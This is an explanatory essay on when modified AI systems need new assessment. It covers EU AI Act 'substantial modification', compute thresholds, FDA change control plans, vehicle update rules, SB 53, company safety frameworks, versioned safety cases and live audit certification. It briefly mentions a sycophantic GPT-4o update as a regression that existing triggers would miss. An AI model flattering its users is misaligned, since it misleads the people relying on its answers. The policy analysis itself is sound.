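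## When a changed system needs a new assessment

A company can stage and reverse its own releases without outside approval, but some systems also need an assessment by a regulator, certification body or auditor. No outsider can examine several changes a week, so most rules require a new assessment only after a *material change*, meaning one large enough to meet a stated criterion. Some criteria measure the change itself, for instance by the computing power used to make it. Others depend on whether the system has a new purpose or on how the change affects its behaviour.

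### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Before release, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, among others. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, explains that a system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The law then treats the system as new. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

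The Act's preamble is slightly broader than the definition, under which a change must actually affect compliance. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system needs a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The difference matters for the layers below the model, where almost any upgrade may affect the answers but few do so noticeably. Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but don't override its articles, so the narrower wording should prevail.

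The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the original conformity assessment. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of that risk assessment.

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a program for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the program to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the program on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist through a setting that the vendor provides. The vendor might replace the program's underlying language model. CERRE leaves these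 cases open because the answer depends partly on what the first assessment covered. A provider that includes a wide range of future changes in the first assessment does more work at the start but less later, and its customers are less likely to trigger a new assessment by accident.

The Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product law, says that manufacturers reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. It also allows them to treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance, which should cover many security patches. For a learned component, though, finding out which aspects are unaffected can take most of the effort of a new assessment.

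The definition also applies to one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program that estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program, from a different vendor, monitors patients afterwards and sets its alarms according to that estimate. Suppose it uses more sensitive alarms for patients whose estimated risk is above 10%. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan declared in advance, and an elderly patient's estimate falls from 12% to 8%. The new estimate may be more accurate, but this patient now gets the less sensitive alarms, which the second vendor tested only against the old estimates. Neither program has had a substantial modification, yet the hospital's system as a whole may have become more dangerous.

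None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws. It also clarified a grace period that lets providers keep selling the same type and model of a system already on the market without meeting the new requirements. If they make a "significant change to the design" after the cut-off date, all the duties apply at once. This gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when changing it would make it safer.

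The Act may also complicate staged rollouts. It exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions", for which high-risk systems have a separate, regulated route. CERRE treats the status of A/B tests on live users under these rules as an open question. A strict reading would make it harder for providers to run trials that could reveal whether a change is harmful.

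### Compute, change plans and approved vehicles

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If each round of retraining takes 0.01% of the original compute, and regulators add the rounds together, the company reaches a third after about 3,300 rounds. At one round every five hours, that takes almost two years. Later training by the original developer doesn't create a new model under these guidelines, but the developer's existing duties continue.

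US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require the manufacturer of a cleared medical device to file a new submission before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to get approval for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA guidance from 2024 divides the plan for an AI device into three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

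For example, the maker of a program that finds lung tumours on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require every version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images, with false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. The maker could then release a version that finds 93% with 8% false alarms without a new submission. The plan would not allow the release of a version that finds only 91%, or of one that also looks for broken ribs, which would be a new use.

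Vehicles have had rules for software updates since January 2021, when UN Regulation 156 came into force. Countries that apply it require manufacturers to have a certified process for managing updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any system covered by the vehicle's *type approval*, the official permission to sell that design. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The regulation therefore requires a brief check of every update and an outside review of only some. Because the manufacturer does the checking, this arrangement depends heavily on whether the authority can trust the manufacturer's process.

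California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The definition can therefore change as the technology does, but two companies can make the same change and only one may have to report it. Developers must publish the report but don't need approval from an outside assessor.

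### What the companies' frameworks count

AI companies' published safety frameworks focus on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so their triggers for a new assessment are mostly gains in capability. Companies defined such a gain quite differently in the versions they published in 2025.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, had the most precise trigger. It called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Comparing with the last assessed model is important because small updates add up. If every update raises effective compute by 5%, the 29th update passes the fourfold threshold, but a comparison with the previous version would never show more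 than a 5% increase.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It covered new frontier models and smaller updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. It also covered deployment changes, such as releasing a model's weights, if they meant the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for a further risk assessment when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

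These triggers suit the dangers they were written for, because a model that has become worse at its job is unlikely to have become better at designing weapons. But they don't cover most of the regressions users complain about. For example, the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update would not have met any of them.

### Three hard cases

Anthropic's 2026 instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short, its 2025 change to load balancing and Cursor's five-hourly checkpoints are useful tests of these definitions. These changes were made to coding tools and chatbots, which mostly fall outside the rules for medical devices, vehicles and high-risk AI, so the table shows what would happen under each rule if a system it covers were changed in a similar way.

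| Rule | What it depends on | Prompt edit that lowers quality | Load-balancing change | Checkpoint every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | Effect on compliance; purpose | Caught if unplanned and it affects compliance, for example on accuracy | Caught on the same condition, once someone finds the effect | Exempt if planned and within assessed limits |
| Commission's compute criterion | Size of the change | Missed: no training | Missed: no training | Missed for a very long time, and never covers the original developer |
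| FDA rules with a change plan | Effect on safety or effectiveness; purpose | Caught if the effect could be significant | Caught on the same condition | Allowed if the plan covers it and each checkpoint passes |
| UN Regulation 156 | Effect on approved systems | Needs a recorded check; outside review if the approval is affected | Probably missed: the servers are outside the vehicle | Needs a recorded check for every checkpoint |
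| SB 53 | Degree of modification, as the developer defines it | Probably missed | Probably missed | Depends on whether the developer adds up the changes |
| Company frameworks of 2025 | Mainly gains in capability | Missed: quality fell | Missed | Caught if the gains add up to enough |

None of the three changes gave the system a new purpose, so a rule based only on purpose would not require a new assessment for any of them. Such a rule is still valuable because it applies when the purpose changes but the software doesn't, as when the retailer starts using the system to rank its own employees.

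Rules based on size have the advantage that a company can apply them before release, because it knows how much compute it has used. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since the prompt edit involved no training and still lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

Rules based on effect cover the most changes in principle, but a provider has to test a change to find out whether it needs testing. Anthropic's engineers regarded the load-balancing change as routine and took days to discover what it had done, so an effect-based rule would not have led them to assess it beforehand. At best, it would have required an assessment afterwards, when they urgently needed to repair the fault.

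Better lists of examples would help providers spot some of these changes in advance. CERRE suggests that regulators sort changes into those affecting the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. Its examples include fine-tuning, new tools, different safety thresholds and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, but not load balancing, compilers, chips or prompts that merely make the system worse. If a regulator adopted these examples unchanged, providers would have little reason to examine two of the three faults. CERRE also suggests numerical performance thresholds, which would be more likely to catch the prompt edit if the test measured the skill it affected.

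### Safety cases tied to versions

A different approach is to record what each conclusion about a system depends on, so that engineers can tell which conclusions to recheck after a change. They can do this with a *safety case*, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but for systems whose designs rarely change.

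The airline's safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Versions it depends on | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds €500 | Proof that the harness rejects larger amounts | Harness; booking system | When either changes |
| At least 85% of answers are right | 1,000 graded answers | Weights; system prompt; documents | When any of them changes, or after 30 days |
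| The safety classifier catches 99% of dangerous answers | Labelled sample of the model's answers | Weights and classifier together | When either changes |

New weights invalidate the second and third claims but not the first. If the booking system starts reading amounts in a different currency unit, only the first claim becomes invalid. The 30-day limit accounts for data drift in passengers' questions over time.

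The third column is itself a claim, and probably the easiest one to get wrong. The airline has left out the serving engine, so an engine upgrade wouldn't invalidate anything. That is reasonable only if the airline has evidence that the engine makes no difference, such as a comparison of answers before and after each upgrade. If it instead listed every layer to be safe, every claim except the one about refunds would lapse with every change. A versioned safety case records these decisions, but engineers still have to make them. Lee and colleagues also point out that an application's owner may depend on a model that its supplier updates without notice. The owner then wouldn't know to retire the evidence affected by the update.

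For systems that change often, Lee and colleagues propose a reusable argument whose main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". It has four supports: 

1. The operator followed a verified procedure for making and reversing changes. 
2. The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks compared with the old version or another system. 
3. Measurements from live use stay within limits set in advance. 
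4. An audit trail shows that someone approved the revised safety case.

The second support is too easy to satisfy. A small test usually misses a modest decline, and the airline could then cite the result as evidence of safety. A better requirement would be evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin, which a small test would not provide. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another of their arguments, for systems whose answers have no agreed standard of correctness. The changed system should be compared with the version last assessed in full, as with Anthropic's compute trigger.

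Their one case study uses that other argument, so it doesn't test the method for updates. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and humans paired with the model 2.8%. Both rates are below the chosen limit of 5%, but the difference between them is less than half a tender, which is weak evidence about which pair is better. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o for retirement, and replacing it in the pilot would be a good first test of the argument for updates.

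*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar approach for robots. A safety claim would name the software version, the body and tools, the tasks and the working conditions it covers, and list the changes that would require restricting or retesting the robot. The paper includes new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, a different payload and new users among these changes. After a minor change, engineers would rerun only the tests connected to it. A change to the robot's core behaviour or physical authority might require evaluating the whole system again.

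Knowing which tests a change affects reduces the work of reassessment. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach incremental certification. When one module changes, assessors re-evaluate only the arguments that the change affects. The goal is for military systems certified in 2025 to run AI models trained on data from 2040 without full recertification. This requires modules with documented interfaces and a record of which evidence depends on which module. The method is still a plan for this use, with a demonstration scheduled between 2027 and 2029. It should work best for conventional modules. New weights can affect nearly every claim about a model's behaviour, so most of the assessment would have to be repeated unless something outside the model limits the harm.

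### Audit conclusions that lapse

An AI system may have changed by the time anyone reads an outside auditor's conclusion about it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and method of deployment, and the changes that would require a re-evaluation. After a material change, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. They call this *live certification*.

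To keep the work manageable, auditors would examine different things at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Each training run, release and serious incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change fastest, such as settings and API behaviour. Suppose the airline's supplier passes an annual review in January, releases a new model in March and changes a safety setting in April. In April, the January finding about governance would still hold, the March release would have had its own review, and the monitor would flag the new setting.

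This plan suits the rate at which each layer changes better than a yearly certificate does, though the automated part may still miss a model that has become slightly worse. It also requires continuing access to a company's private systems, and Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest of their four levels of assurance aren't yet feasible.

Other fields already use parts of this idea. Companies with information-security certificates have to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses when conditions change, and aviation organisations must seek an amended approval when they no longer meet the requirements of their current one. Certificates for vehicle updates expire after three years. But these schemes mostly certify an organisation and its procedures, which change much less often than a model. An automatic downgrade for AI systems would need an agreed definition of the changes that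 trigger it, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, including how large a change in capability would have to be. They also want auditors to avoid overreacting to small changes.

### How broad the trigger should be

A broad trigger for reassessment catches more changes but leaves less time for each. An operator that adopts every new serving engine, driver, chip and leading model would make about 36 changes a year. If a thorough assessment takes one team three weeks, assessing every change would take that team 108 weeks. The operator could hire two more teams to keep up, but a single team would have less than a week and a half for each change. For checkpoints that arrive every five hours, only automated tests are fast enough.

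Limiting the trigger to the seven model changes reduces the work to 21 weeks but leaves the other 29 changes with no outside assessment. Even if each of those had only a 1% chance of a serious unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one over a year would be about 25%. Supporters of narrow triggers can reply that the model changes are probably riskier, and that seven thorough assessments may find problems that 36 hurried ones would miss. This argument seems right for dangerous capabilities, which mostly come from the model, but less convincing for reliability, since many documented failures in recent years began in prompts, compilers and routing.

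A compromise is to give every change a short check and use the result to decide which changes need further assessment, as the vehicle rules do. This works if the short check can detect the relevant harm. Anthropic's prompt instruction would also have passed a short check that used the evaluations the company first ran.

Approving a range of changes in advance avoids the choice between constant and occasional assessment. It suits the X-ray program, whose output is simple and whose mistakes an assessor can count using a fixed set of images. Even there, the maker has to avoid retraining until a version passes by chance, and has to replace the test images if the scanners or patients change. A chatbot's answers are far more varied. A plan that set limits for correctness and speed would have allowed the flattering GPT-4o update unless it also set a limit for flattery.

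Some of a model's effects can be limited without predicting what it will do. If the airline's harness blocks refunds above €500 and limits the total paid each day, an assessor could approve future models in advance for handling refunds only, because the assessor would know the most they could pay out. The approval would lapse if someone changed the harness or the booking system. It would not cover the assistant's advice, which has no comparable limit.
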